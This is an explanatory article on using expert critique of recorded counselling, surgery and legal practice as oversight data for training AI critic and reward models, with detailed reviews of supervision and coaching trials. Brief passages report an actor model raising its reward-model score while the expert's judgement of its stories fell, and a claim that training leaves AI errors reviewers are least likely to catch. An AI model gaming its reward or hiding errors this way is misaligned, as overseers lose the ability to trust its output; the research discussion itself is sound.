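# Expert critique of recorded practice as a source of oversight data

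## What is expert critique of recorded practice, and how can it serve as oversight data?

Expert critique of recorded practice is an experienced practitioner's commentary on a recording of someone's skilled work. A clinical supervisor listens to a trainee therapist's session, a surgical coach watches video of an operation, or a moot court judge reviews a law student's argument in a practice case. Each picks out particular acts, explains what is wrong or right about them and suggests something better. The professions developed this kind of review for teaching. Its use as data for artificial intelligence (AI) is recent. It attracts interest because much of the work developers want AI models to do has no answer key, so someone who knows the work has to judge it. Expert judgements can become *oversight data*, meaning data that people use to judge, correct or train AI behaviour, or to train other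 models to judge it.

### From a supervisor's remark to a data record

Take an invented case. A man tells a trainee counsellor that he has not opened his post since his mother's funeral, because he is frightened of what is in it. The counsellor replies, "I'm sorry about your mother. You'll be fine, you're obviously a strong person." The man says, "I suppose so," and starts talking about the traffic. Later the supervisor plays the recording, stops it at the reply and explains the problem. Someone who wanted to keep that explanation as data might store it like this:

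| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Second session; the client has just said that he is afraid to open his post |
| Act | "I'm sorry about your mother. You'll be fine, you're obviously a strong person." |
| Location of the fault | From "You'll be fine" onwards, at 14 min 20 s |
| Critique | The counsellor comforts the client before finding out what he fears. The client takes the subject as closed and drops it. |
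| Correction | "I'm sorry about your mother. What do you think might be in those letters?" |
| Severity | Moderate |
| Reviewer | Supervisor 07, 15 years in practice, worked from audio and transcript |

False reassurance is a common mistake. In *Nursing Students' Experiences with Computer Simulation-Based Communication Education*, it was the most frequent unhelpful pattern in students' conversations with both a depressed and a psychotic patient. Patients can hear it as a sign that the professional does not take the problem seriously, and they stop exploring it. It can also be dangerous. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *First, Do No Harm*, describe a client who hints at suicidal thoughts and a novice who answers that the client's family surely loves them. The reply sounds kind but skips the risk assessment. Similar words therefore deserve different severity ratings in different contexts,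 which is a reason to store severity and context together.

Existing datasets fill some of these fields and leave others empty. Xu and colleagues store the conversation with a quotation of the faulty utterance, the category of mistake and the written feedback. They treat supervision as three steps in order: find the utterance *s* in the dialogue *H*, name the category of mistake *m*, then write the feedback *f*. In symbols,

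P(f, m, s | H) = P(s | H) · P(m | H, s) · P(f | H, s, m),

so an error in locating the fault carries over into everything after it. Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*, add the goal that the counsellor's reply should have served. In *SEFORA* (2026), a collection of student essays, instructors attached 5,684 annotations to exact spans of text. The reviewer field is easy to lose. The research and essay data in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a study of whether a program can recover experts' criteria from their comments, do not consistently identify who wrote which comment. Without that field nobody can later check whether two comments conflict because two experts disagree.

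### The basic training terms

A language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. *Supervised fine-tuning* is further training of such a model to reproduce text that its developers supply. Each training example has two parts: the *context*, which the model only reads, and the *target text*, which it learns to produce. Training adjusts the model to reduce the quantity

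L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the context and yₜ is the t-th piece of the target text. Only the target appears in the sum. The counsellor's premature reassurance can sit on either side of that line. As context, it is something for the model to read and respond to, while as target text it is something the model learns to say.

Other methods use judgements instead of text to copy. A *preference label* records which of two responses a judge thinks better. A *reward model* scores responses. Developers often build one from preference labels, by fitting a score r such that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). They can then use the scores to train another model by reinforcement learning, in which that model produces many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A *critic model* finds and explains faults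 in another's work. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for judging work. A counselling rubric might include "explores the client's worry before offering comfort". The *actor model* does the task itself, here the counselling.

### What a critique carries

Suppose the supervisor had only given the trainee's reply a score of 4 out of 10. A cold reply, a clumsy question or a breach of confidentiality might also earn a 4, so neither a person nor a model could tell from the number which fault to fix. *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), a large video collection of people dancing, cooking, climbing, repairing bicycles and doing other skilled tasks, includes both scores and expert comments. One dancer received a 5, and the expert explained what to change: the hands should be higher, in a straight line in front of the dancer at shoulder height.

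A preference label gives a little more information, since it ranks the correction above the original reply. But the two replies in the counselling example differ in several ways, including whether they end in a question, mention the letters, or praise the client. A reward model trained only on the label could learn to favour replies that end in a question. The critique narrows the possible explanations by identifying the difference that mattered.

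A clean example, meaning a performance chosen or made to be correct, also leaves out information. It shows one good reply to a frightened client, but not that reassurance was the tempting alternative, why reassurance would have failed, or when it would have been fine. A critique can supply these details about a moment, but it often conveys less about the whole performance. A clean recording of a full session shows pacing, tone and structure that no remark about a single sentence can convey, and an overall score sums up a performance in a way that twenty separate remarks do not.

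*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with language feedback, orders methods by how much of the original judgement they preserve. At one end, the model trains on the input, the full critique and a revised output. Methods in the middle reduce annotators' views of each step in a solution to one score per step. Those at the far end reduce a comparison of two whole responses to a single number. Step scores show where a fault lies without explaining it, and they still clearly outperform scores for the final result alone, so the location is useful even without the reasons. The survey also warns that a model trained on full critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including wrong ones. Compact labels are also much easier to collect in bulk.

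### One record, two uses

The record about the unopened post can train an actor model or a model that judges actors, and the training examples look quite different.

To train the actor, a developer might use the conversation up to the client's remark as context and the correction as target text. The model then learns the better reply from an example that leaves out the mistake. If the context also includes the faulty reply and the critique, the model instead learns to use criticism to correct a reply.

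A critic model is given the conversation, including the faulty reply, and trained to produce the location of the fault and the critique. A reward model can be trained on a low score for the original reply or on a preference for the correction over it. Training the actor requires the correction, but a critic can be trained without one. The critic's training data must still include the mistake, because a model cannot practise finding faults in material that has none.

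Xu and colleagues ran into this difference. The open counselling datasets they considered were built to train good AI counsellors, so the makers had vetted the dialogues and filtered out the errors that a supervisor must learn to catch. Real conversations with labelled violations were not available, so Xu and colleagues generated simulated ones with deliberate mistakes. The usual training goal of matching a correct answer also suits a counsellor better than a supervisor. A supervisor who says only that line 3 breaks the principle of non-judgement is correct but teaches the trainee very little.

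A bad correction in the actor's training set may spoil some of the actor's replies, but a bad critique in the critic's training set can distort the critic's judgement of every actor it later oversees.

### Why expert judgement is scarce

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when human attention is limited or when the systems outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) attributes the first half of this definition to Amodei and colleagues (2016) and the second to Bowman and colleagues (2022). In an example from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken, and someone then has to check the answers. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including debates in which two models argue before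 a judge. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

Some work avoids the problem because a program can check it, such as code with unit tests or a mathematics exercise with a known answer. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call the remaining tasks "fuzzy", meaning that nobody can verify them easily and objectively. Counselling is fuzzy, and so is much of the judgement in surgery and advocacy. They focus on cases where experts can still judge the work but the model produces far more of it than they can read. Critique of recorded practice is also such a case.

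When Ye and Benton trained a model to write short stories directly on an expert's grades, the run used about 100,000 grades, which was possible only because a stronger language model played the expert. For *Ego-Exo4D*, 52 human experts worked for more than 6,000 hours and produced 117,812 comments. A grade for a story is not equivalent to a comment on a jump shot, but one training run on one task may use up a collection of that size. This makes it appealing to train a critic or reward model on a modest number of expert judgements and have it judge the rest.

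*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research will make errors unlike human ones, and that training pressure will leave behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. If that holds for other fuzzy work, recordings of trainees are an incomplete guide to AI errors, however many hours are collected, because they contain the mistakes that people make.

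### Comments written for people

Professional reviewers write for a learner who was there, knows the case and can ask what they meant. Some of the qualities that make their comments good for teaching make them hard to use as data. The instructors in *SEFORA* mostly invited the student to reflect and seldom prescribed a change, so for many comments the correction field would be empty. Colleagues can also leave out things they both already know. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) examined a random sample of 383 pairs of code change and comment from a widely used code review dataset, and found that 184 of them (48%) were a poor fit for teaching a model to write useful comments from the change alone. Software is very different from therapy, but the result is a reason not to treat an archive of reviews as a finished dataset.

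AI research has also drawn on the three professions in different ways. *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* (2025) uses the actual feedback trainers gave trainees during operations, and notes that large collections of this kind are rare because of privacy rules and the cost of experts' time. In counselling, Xu and colleagues worked with simulated sessions. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) uses transcripts of real arguments before the US Supreme Court, but the task is to predict what a justice will say next. A justice's hard question may expose a weakness in an argument, but it is not a critique of the advocate, who is not told what went wrong or how to fix it.

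### The comparison that would settle the matter

Whether all this trouble is worthwhile depends on a comparison with the cheaper alternative, which is to collect good performances and let the learner imitate them. Two factors are in play, the quality of the performance and the presence of commentary, and together they give four kinds of material:

| | Without commentary | With commentary |
|---|---|---|
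| **Flawed performance** | The premature reassurance, with no remark | The premature reassurance and the supervisor's critique |
| **Clean performance** | A good reply, with no remark | A good reply and an explanation of why it works |

The tempting experiment sets the top right cell against the bottom left: criticised mistakes against uncommented clean examples. Those two cells differ in both factors, so the result cannot show which one did the work. Write Y for learners' average result on a later test. Then

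Y(flawed, commented) − Y(clean, uncommented) = [Y(flawed, commented) − Y(flawed, uncommented)] + [Y(flawed, uncommented) − Y(clean, uncommented)].

The first bracket is what commentary adds to a flawed performance, and the second is what the flaw itself adds or takes away. The experiment measures only their sum.

Suppose criticised mistakes lead to 70 points and uncommented clean examples to 60. That same gap can have different causes. If uncommented mistakes lead to 50 and commented clean examples to 80, commentary adds 20 points and the flaw lowers the score by 10, so the best data to buy is expert explanation of good work. If uncommented mistakes lead to 70 and commented clean examples to 60, commentary adds nothing and the experts weren't needed. The two factors may also interact, for instance if an explanation helps more when there is a mistake to explain, and detecting that requires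 all four scores.

When a critique ends with a better reply, the learner gets a good example as well as the criticism, so in a fair test either every group sees the corrected reply or none does.

Ye and Benton nearly test one side of this table. In their story-writing experiment, a reward model trained only on the expert's scores broke down within 200 training steps after every update, as the actor kept raising its score while the expert's opinion of the stories fell. A reward model trained on the same quantity of full written judgements held up well enough for the actor to do as well as one trained directly on the expert. This is evidence for commentary, but the "expert" was a language model, each method had only one or two runs, and the reward models differed in form as well as in data, since one gave only a number and the other wrote out its reasoning before scoring. The experiment also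 didn't compare flawed stories with clean ones.

*Ego-Exo4D* could supply material for all four cells. Its performers range from beginners to professionals, and its experts comment on strengths as well as faults, so a researcher could sort the clips by quality and hide the commentary from half of the learners. But the good and bad clips would often show different people, so a cleaner test would have the same person perform the same task well and badly.

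## How does clinical supervision turn a recorded session into critique?

Clinical supervision is a series of meetings in which a senior practitioner reviews a therapist's work with patients. Several countries require it as part of training. The therapist may bring a recording of a session or only describe it, which affects what the supervisor can criticise. With a recording, they can stop at a single sentence and look at what the patient did next.

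Chaszczewicz and colleagues interviewed three senior psychotherapists, each with more than 20 years' experience supervising novices, about how they give feedback. They also asked the therapists to comment on a transcript of a supportive conversation as they would for a student. Three people are too few to represent the profession, but the interviews describe the work in detail, and trials of supervision cover some of the other steps.

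### From the recording to the comment

According to one of the supervisors, students usually start with classes in basic skills such as listening and asking open-ended questions. After their first year, they begin to see clients and tape the sessions, and a supervisor goes over the tapes with them. Another supervisor also asks for a transcript, to show the student that "what you did here led to this, which led to this".

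The person under review often chooses which session to submit. In *ComOn-Coaching*, a German trial of coaching for doctors who treat cancer, the doctors selected the patients whose consultations they filmed. In *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*, Miller, Yahne and colleagues (2004) asked addiction counsellors to send in a session that showed them at their best, and analysed 20 minutes of it. Recordings chosen this way show what people can do when they expect to be judged. An archive of them probably contains fewer serious mistakes than routine work does.

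Two of the three supervisors said they start with what the student did well. They then go through the transcript line by line. In the conversation they were given, a person was grieving for a close friend who had died a few years earlier. The helper replied that the friend had "filled your time fondly", and guessed that the person had felt empty ever since. One supervisor objected that this reply interpreted the person's statement when the helper should have been drawing more out of it.

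The supervisor next asks what the student was trying to achieve with the reply, because whether a remark is right depends on its purpose. "Did you sleep last night?" is a sensible question when a counsellor needs a fact, but a poor one when the client is about to say something difficult. The supervisor then asks what else the student could have said that would have let the client go deeper. Both times, the supervisor prefers to let the student work out the answer.

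Supervisors also adjust their wording to the trainee, so a mild comment may concern a serious fault. One supervisor described wondering what a trainee is like as a person, whether they listen, and how to phrase a point so that the trainee can take it in.

Some supervision includes rehearsal as well as critique. Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017), in *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, tested half-hour telephone sessions that followed a manual. Supervisor and trainee agreed on an agenda, reviewed the last homework and discussed the trainee's recording. They then spent the largest part of the session on role-plays based on segments of that recording, with the supervisor demonstrating skills. The trainee left with one or two skills to practise. If such sessions work, the rehearsal may contribute as much as the critique.

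### How a critique differs from a competence score

Both trials taught motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people talk themselves into a change, such as drinking less. On the competence scale that Beckman and colleagues used, a coder listens to 20 minutes of a session, gives five overall ratings from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy, and sorts the counsellor's utterances into seven categories. The main categories are questions, open or closed, and reflections, in which the counsellor gives back what the client has said. A reflection is complex if it adds some meaning. To reach "beginning proficiency", a counsellor must, among other things, offer at least one reflection per question, and at least half of the questions must be open and at least 40% of the reflections complex.

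Suppose a trainee asks 16 questions, 6 of them open, and offers 8 reflections, 2 of them complex. The ratio of reflections to questions is 8/16 = 0.5, the share of open questions is 6/16 = 37.5% and the share of complex reflections is 2/8 = 25%. The trainee falls short on all three measures and now knows to ask fewer closed questions. But one of the ten closed questions may have stopped the client from disclosing something important, while the other nine did no harm. The trainee could reach the 50% threshold for open questions by rephrasing two of the harmless ones. A supervisor would identify the harmful question and explain how it affected the client.

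A researcher can use scores to compare hundreds of sessions before and after training, if coders agree well enough on the ratings. The Swedish supervisors used both, and started from the scores when discussing particular moments.

### What the trainee's own account leaves out

A therapist who does not notice a mistake cannot report it. Miller and colleagues asked clinicians before training whether they felt proficient in motivational interviewing, and compared their answers with the tapes. The answers correlated at 0.21 with the coders' overall rating, so self-assessment accounted for about 4% of the variation in rated skill. Agreement with the statement "I am a good listener" was unrelated to the ratio of reflections to questions (r = −0.02), and clinicians who agreed more strongly made somewhat fewer complex reflections (r = −0.24).

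Training can make this worse. In an earlier pilot study by the same group, probation officers' tapes showed only modest gains after a two-day workshop. The officers nonetheless believed they had acquired the method, and they were less interested in learning more about it.

These are answers to questionnaires, and a trainee who describes a session in detail to a good supervisor may reveal more. But the supervisor still hears only what the trainee noticed and remembered, and cannot quote the sentence that went wrong. Such a critique is of little use for training a critic model, because the training data must include the faulty act itself.

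### Does feedback on recorded sessions change practice?

Miller and colleagues randomly assigned 140 licensed clinicians to five kinds of training. One group received only a manual and training videos while it waited for a workshop. The other four attended a two-day workshop. Afterward, one of these four received feedback on its recordings, one received up to six half-hour coaching calls, one received both, and one received nothing more. Four months later, the clinicians sent in a recorded session with a real client. The table gives each group's average overall rating on a seven-point scale, on which 5 was the standard for therapists in clinical trials.

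| Training | Before | At four months | Usable recordings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual and videos only | 3.65 | 4.13 | 23 of 23 |
| Workshop | 3.29 | 4.14 | 14 of 24 |
| Workshop and feedback | 3.82 | 5.13 | 23 of 33 |
| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 5.04 | 28 of 34 |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 3.65 | 5.44 | 18 of 26 |

The pattern favours follow-up after the workshop, but the statistics are less clear. Miller and colleagues found no significant difference between the four workshop groups when they compared them on all six measures together (p = 0.74). Only the overall rating separated the groups. Many clinicians also stopped sending recordings, and by twelve months the researchers had usable recordings from 45% of clinicians. The clients' behaviour gives some further support for follow-up, since the group with both feedback and coaching was the only one whose real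 clients talked more about changing and resisted less than before the training.

The feedback in this trial was a report that compared a clinician's scores with expert levels and explained the codes, rather than a line-by-line critique. Coaches discussed a clinician's scores only in the group that received both feedback and coaching. The trial is therefore evidence for continued contact with experts, but only indirect evidence for comments on particular sentences.

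Beckman and colleagues tested something closer to the supervision the interviewees described. They invited 1,165 Swedish practitioners, mostly in health care and social services, of whom 174 agreed to take part and 126 finished. Half were to attend an ordinary workshop, and half a workshop followed by six monthly supervision sessions on their recordings. After six months the supervised group had improved more, but most participants in the trial were still below beginning proficiency. The supervised group had also recorded five extra conversations with actors playing patients, so it had more practice as well as more feedback. The coders who scored the recordings knew who had received supervision.

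Reviews suggest that the timing and amount of feedback and coaching matter. Schwalbe, Oh and Zweben, in *Sustaining motivational interviewing*, start from earlier findings that skills fade after a workshop without feedback and coaching. Alcohol Treatment Guidelines' *What Are the Most Effective Methods for Training Providers* summarises a meta-analysis of 21 studies, in which three or four sessions of feedback and coaching after the workshop maintained skills for six months, while skills declined moderately without them. Enhancements to the workshop, including feedback on audio recordings, made no difference. The Swedish trial only partly fits this pattern, because its unsupervised group largely kept what it had learned.

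### Do patients get better?

The evidence is much weaker when the outcome is the patient's health. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* (Kühne, Maas and colleagues, 2019) searched three databases and found only 15 empirical studies. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) used broader criteria and found 32, including 13 with data that could be pooled. It expressed each effect as *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

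| Outcome | Comparisons | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists' competence | 7 | 0.47 | −0.14 to 1.07 |
| Alliance between therapist and patient | 8 | 0.52 | −0.24 to 1.27 |
| Patients' symptoms (negative means fewer) | 9 | −0.24 | −0.48 to 0.00 |

All three effects are in the hoped-for direction, but none is statistically significant, and Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence for each as very low. Supervision had a large effect on competence compared with no supervision (g = 0.95), though this estimate comes from only three comparisons. The effect was close to zero compared with another form of supervision (g = 0.12, four comparisons). Many of the studies behind this second estimate compared formats, such as video review and verbal report, so the advantage of working from a recording remains unproven. In one trial, consultation that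 included listening to session audio did no better for patients than no consultation. The researchers suspected that listening had used up time for discussing the cases.

Some of these studies may understate the benefit of supervision. One trial randomly assigned patients, and the same therapists received supervision for some patients but not others, so they could easily have applied what they learned to both. A more basic difficulty is that the link between a therapist's rated competence and the patient's recovery is uncertain. Schreyer and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found no relation and a smaller one that found a weak relation. A critic model trained on supervisors' comments would learn what supervisors consider good practice. It is unclear how closely that matches what helps patients, and collecting more comments of the same kind will not settle the question.

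### FeedbackESConv, a dataset modelled on supervision

Chaszczewicz and colleagues used their interviews to design a dataset, FeedbackESConv. Four one-hour design sessions with the senior supervisors led to a five-part scheme. Four of its parts are filled in below for the reply about the dead friend, which the instructions for annotators also use as an example.

| Part | What the annotator decides | The reply about the friend |
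|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Is the reply good enough as it stands? | No |
| Goal and alignment | What should a reply achieve here, and how could this one come closer? | Learn more about the person's problem and experience |
| Areas for improvement | Which of eight skills need work? | Reflections (it assumes too much), questions (too narrow) and empathy |
| Alternative | What could the helper have said? | "It sounds like she was really important to you", then questions about what the friends did together |

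In the optional fifth part, annotators can praise any of the same eight skills, even when the reply is faulty. The remaining skills are suggestions, validation, self-disclosure, professionalism and structure.

Real counselling data are sensitive, so instead of therapy sessions the researchers used 400 conversations from ESConv, a public dataset in which crowd workers with very brief training played the helper. They first discarded conversations that were off topic, full of jokes or mostly about the crowdsourcing platform. Two annotators, each with more than ten years of professional mental health practice, then reviewed the helpers' replies, working from drafts by the language model GPT-4. They marked 3,458 of the 8,179 utterances they reviewed (42.3%) as needing improvement.

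Suggestions were the only skill for which annotators criticised these helpers more often than they praised them, at 1,159 times against 259. By comparison, they praised empathy 3,313 times and criticised it 1,185 times. The instructions list premature advice and telling people what to do among the typical faults. Untrained helpers may commonly make these mistakes, but a collection from trainee therapists could look quite different.

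The dataset does not preserve every part of the original supervision. The interviewed supervisors asked students for their goals and for other possible replies, whereas in the dataset the annotator supplies both. Annotators also had to phrase criticism gently, with expressions such as "it might be better to", and the scheme has no field for severity, so harmful advice and a slightly narrow question can receive the same mild wording. The annotators read whole conversations, but the model that Chaszczewicz and colleagues trained on the data received only the reply and the utterances before it. It therefore could not use the client's reaction, although one supervisor wanted a transcript in order to see what a reply led to.

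Because the model both judges replies and proposes alternatives, the researchers could test its advice by replacing the original reply with a proposed alternative and having the model judge it again. Advice that fails this test is probably bad. They generated several pieces of feedback for each reply and trained the model to prefer the feedback that scored best on this test. In a sample of 20 conversations, experts preferred the higher-scoring feedback in 63% of cases and the lower-scoring in 8%. However, if the model's standard for good counselling is wrong, its mistaken suggestions will still pass.

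### Practice with and without feedback

Xu and colleagues cite FeedbackESConv as a forerunner of their own collection of simulated ethical mistakes. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests the dataset's value for teaching most directly, through a randomised trial that used the feedback model trained on it.

The 94 participants had some background in psychology, social work, nursing or counselling and less than a year of related experience. Each held three typed conversations with patients played by a language model. The first and last were ten-minute tests. The middle one was 20 minutes of practice, during which only half of the participants could read the model's feedback on their replies. Automatic classifiers then measured the share of each person's replies that used a skill well or, for suggestions, poorly. The table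 shows the change from the first conversation to the last, in percentage points.

| Skill | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (p = 0.001) | +5.4 (p = 0.12) | 15.0 (p = 0.001) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (p = 0.39) | +3.7 (p = 0.03) | 2.3 (p = 0.32) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (p = 0.42) | +6.6 (p = 0.02) | 4.1 (p = 0.30) |
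| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (p = 0.01) | −5.5 (p = 0.06) | 0.4 (p = 0.91) |

The last column tests the effect of feedback, and only empathy shows a clear difference there. Louie and colleagues report that feedback also improved reflections and questions, but they base this on the feedback group improving significantly on both while the other group did not. Most of the difference in empathy comes from a decline in the group without feedback, so feedback mainly prevented the loss of a skill. The simulated patients resisted advice, which seems to have taught both groups to give less of it. The patients did not respond any better to empathy, so people who practised alone had no reason to keep it up. Those people became more confident in their listening and questioning even as their empathy declined.

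The trial cannot separate the effect of criticism from the effect of examples, because every critical comment came with a better reply. The examples may have mattered, since participants who saw more suggested replies with strong empathy showed more empathy afterwards, allowing for their starting level. The same did not hold for reflections or questions. The trial had no group with a human supervisor and no group without AI. It also measured skill within a single 75-minute session with simulated patients, so it does not show whether any change lasts or carries over to real clients.

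The measurement is also weak because Louie and colleagues trained their classifiers mainly on FeedbackESConv, the same dataset used to train the feedback model. A participant who followed the model's advice would tend to score well even if the two annotators' idea of good counselling were wrong. Ratings by independent experts who did not know each participant's group would have been a stronger test.

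Participants questioned some of the model's feedback. One, who had experience with substance use, found the model's emphasis on empathy "a little scary" in the case of a veteran with addiction problems, and said they would have called child protection services. Others noticed the model contradicting its earlier advice. One participant received criticism on six of seven replies and concluded that nothing would ever be right for the AI. Louie and colleagues suspect that the model flags more problems than a human supervisor would, and suggest comparing its rate of criticism with supervisors'.

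## How do surgeons and coaches critique video of skilled performance?

A transcript keeps most of what a therapy supervisor needs because therapy is largely talk, but reviewing an operation requires video that shows the surgeon's movements. In keyhole (laparoscopic) and robotic surgery, the surgeon already works from the video of a small camera inside the body, so a hospital only has to save it. Surgeons then score the video on a scale or go through it with the person who operated, as a coach would. Trainers also comment aloud while a trainee is operating, and AI researchers have used those comments as data too.

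### Scoring a video

The usual scale is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills, or OSATS. In the version used by Chartrand, Soucisse and colleagues (2021), in *Self-directed learning by video as a means to improve technical skills*, the rater gives 1 to 5 points for each of seven items:

- respect for tissues
- time and motion
- instrument handling
- knowledge of instruments
- flow of operation
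- use of assistants
- knowledge of the specific procedure

The total runs from 7 to 35. The rater also passes or fails the performance on overall impression, without a cut-off score.

The separate items give more information than a single grade would. A surgeon who tears tissue but wastes no time might get 2 for respect for tissues and 5 for time and motion, while a gentle, slow colleague gets the reverse and the same total. Like the competence scores used in counselling, though, the item scores don't locate or explain a particular fault. They are also noisy. The totals from the two surgeons who rated the videos for Chartrand and colleagues correlated at only 0.58.

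### Coaching from a video

*Educational value of surgical telementoring* describes video coaching as the review of a recording after an operation in which the coach took no part. The coach sets goals for the individual surgeon, judges the current performance against them and draws up a plan.

Some coaches follow a fixed sequence, such as GROW (goals, reality, options, wrap-up), which comes from business coaching. For example, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who has sewn two ends of bowel together might have the goal of a join that does not leak. For "reality", the coach stops the video at the fourth stitch and points out that it is twice as far from its neighbour as the others are. They discuss options, such as placing the corner stitches first, and wrap up by agreeing what the resident will practise before the next session.

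Much of the critique in such a conversation is in questions and the trainee's answers, so a developer would have to reconstruct it. In a trial by Abbott and colleagues, coaches instead recorded a voice-over on an edited video of the trainee's own knot-tying. This format is closer to finished data because the comments and the performance are already on the same timeline.

### Comments spoken during the operation

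*Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* defines live feedback as any dialogue meant to change a trainee's thinking or behaviour during surgery. Such feedback includes remarks like "stop" and "don't buzz", where buzzing means burning or sealing tissue with an electric current.

A live trainer has to protect the patient and often speaks before a mistake happens. If the trainee obeys, the video shows no mistake. A coach who reviews the recording later can see what each action led to and has time to discuss the reasoning behind it. CRICO's *Complementing Operating Room Teaching With Video-Based Coaching* (2017) summarises a study in which Hu and colleagues concluded that video coaching may be particularly useful for teaching decision-making and for tailoring instruction to each resident.

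### Does video coaching improve technique?

*Video Killed the Radio Star* (Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 randomised trials, with 382 participants in total, that compared video coaching with some other training. Trainees had one to ten coaching sessions of 10 to 45 minutes each. The table gives the difference between coached and uncoached groups in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

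| Trials | Final score | Improvement from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All with usable data | 0.71 (0.37 to 1.04) | 0.98 (0.61 to 1.35) |
| Comparison group had no specific feedback | 1.58 (0.45 to 2.70) | 1.26 (0.40 to 2.11) |
| Comparison group had individual feedback without video | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.97) | 1.08 (0.61 to 1.56) |
| Comparison group had training videos, slides or similar | Higher with coaching, not significant | Higher with coaching, not significant |
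| Coaches followed a validated model such as GROW | 0.46 (−0.13 to 1.05) | 1.06 (0.43 to 1.68) |

A difference of 0.71 means that the average coached trainee outscored about three quarters of the comparison group. Coaching helped whether trainees had one session or several, and whether they worked on patients or on models.

Anderson and colleagues rated the trials as generally sound, with one exception, but participants in every trial knew whether they were getting coaching. The trials were also small, and only one had more than 50 participants. Eleven of the 15 used simulated tasks, such as suturing artificial skin, and five studied undergraduates. The result is therefore better supported for beginners doing simulated tasks than for surgeons operating on patients.

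Video coaching combines an expert's comments with the chance to watch oneself, and only a few trials separate the effects of the two. Backstein and colleagues had 29 orthopaedic residents repair simulated fractures under three conditions: a coached video review, a review of their own video alone, and no specific feedback. They found no difference between the conditions. Phillips and colleagues gave 71 students 20 minutes either with an expert or alone with their own video and an expert's video. The coached students improved more, but the difference was not significant. Dickerson and colleagues also found no significant difference between coaching with and without the video. The trials support video coaching as a whole, but they provide little evidence of how much the expert's comments add once trainees can watch themselves, which matters more to anyone who wants to buy those comments as data.

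Chartrand and colleagues filmed 22 surgical residents in Montreal joining two ends of pig bowel. Half then received a five-minute video of an experienced surgeon doing the same task well and explaining the key steps, while the other half carried on with their normal duties. About three weeks later everyone repeated the task, and two surgeons who did not know which group each resident was in scored the videos. The residents who received the expert video rose from 23.9 to 29.6 points on the OSATS skill scale, and the others from 23.6 to 27.1. The difference between the groups' final scores was not significant (p = 0.28), but with groups this small it is hard to tell whether the video helped.

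The gap of 2.5 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, almost the same as the pooled effect of coaching on final scores. With 11 residents in each group, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.6 points or more, so it does not show that a good example without coaching is ineffective.

### Do higher scores mean safer operations?

All of these trials measured skill rather than whether patients benefit. The best-known evidence on patient benefit comes from *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013). Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with risk-adjusted complication rates from a registry of 10,343 patients.

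| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Further operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

That association is striking given that it rests on one video per surgeon. It links expert judgement of recorded surgery to outcomes, which has not yet been shown for supervisors' judgement of therapy. It does not show that better technique caused the better results. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, a follow-up on another operation, reports that the top-rated surgeons performed 240 obesity operations a year and the bottom-rated 105. The top-rated surgeons' teams and hospitals may therefore also have had more practice in looking after these patients.

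*Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal, objected that the finding might not hold for other kinds of surgery. The follow-up gives that objection some support. It compared surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy, in which the surgeon removes part of the stomach. The rates were 5.7% for the top-rated group, 6.4% for the middle and 5.5% for the bottom, with no significant difference. A reward model trained on ratings of one operation might therefore predict little about a different one.

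Other studies rated videos of the same operations whose outcomes they tracked. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*, a review, describes 61 keyhole stomach operations in which an OSATS score of 29 or less was associated with higher odds of a major complication (odds ratio 6.49, confidence interval 1.6 to 26.39), though the size of the effect is very uncertain. In 175 videos of rectal surgery, raters counted individual errors, including near misses, and patients whose operations contained more errors had more early complications. Counting errors is closer to critique than giving an overall score, because the rater has to find each error.

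These studies don't show that coaching reduces complications. The coaching trials mostly measured how trainees scored when working on models, while the outcome studies tracked practising surgeons without coaching them.

### From a trainer's speech to instrument, action and target

*Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* starts from live comments recorded during 33 robot-assisted operations. Surgeons wore wireless microphones, and the researchers synchronised the sound with the video from inside the body, which gave them 4,210 transcribed pieces of feedback.

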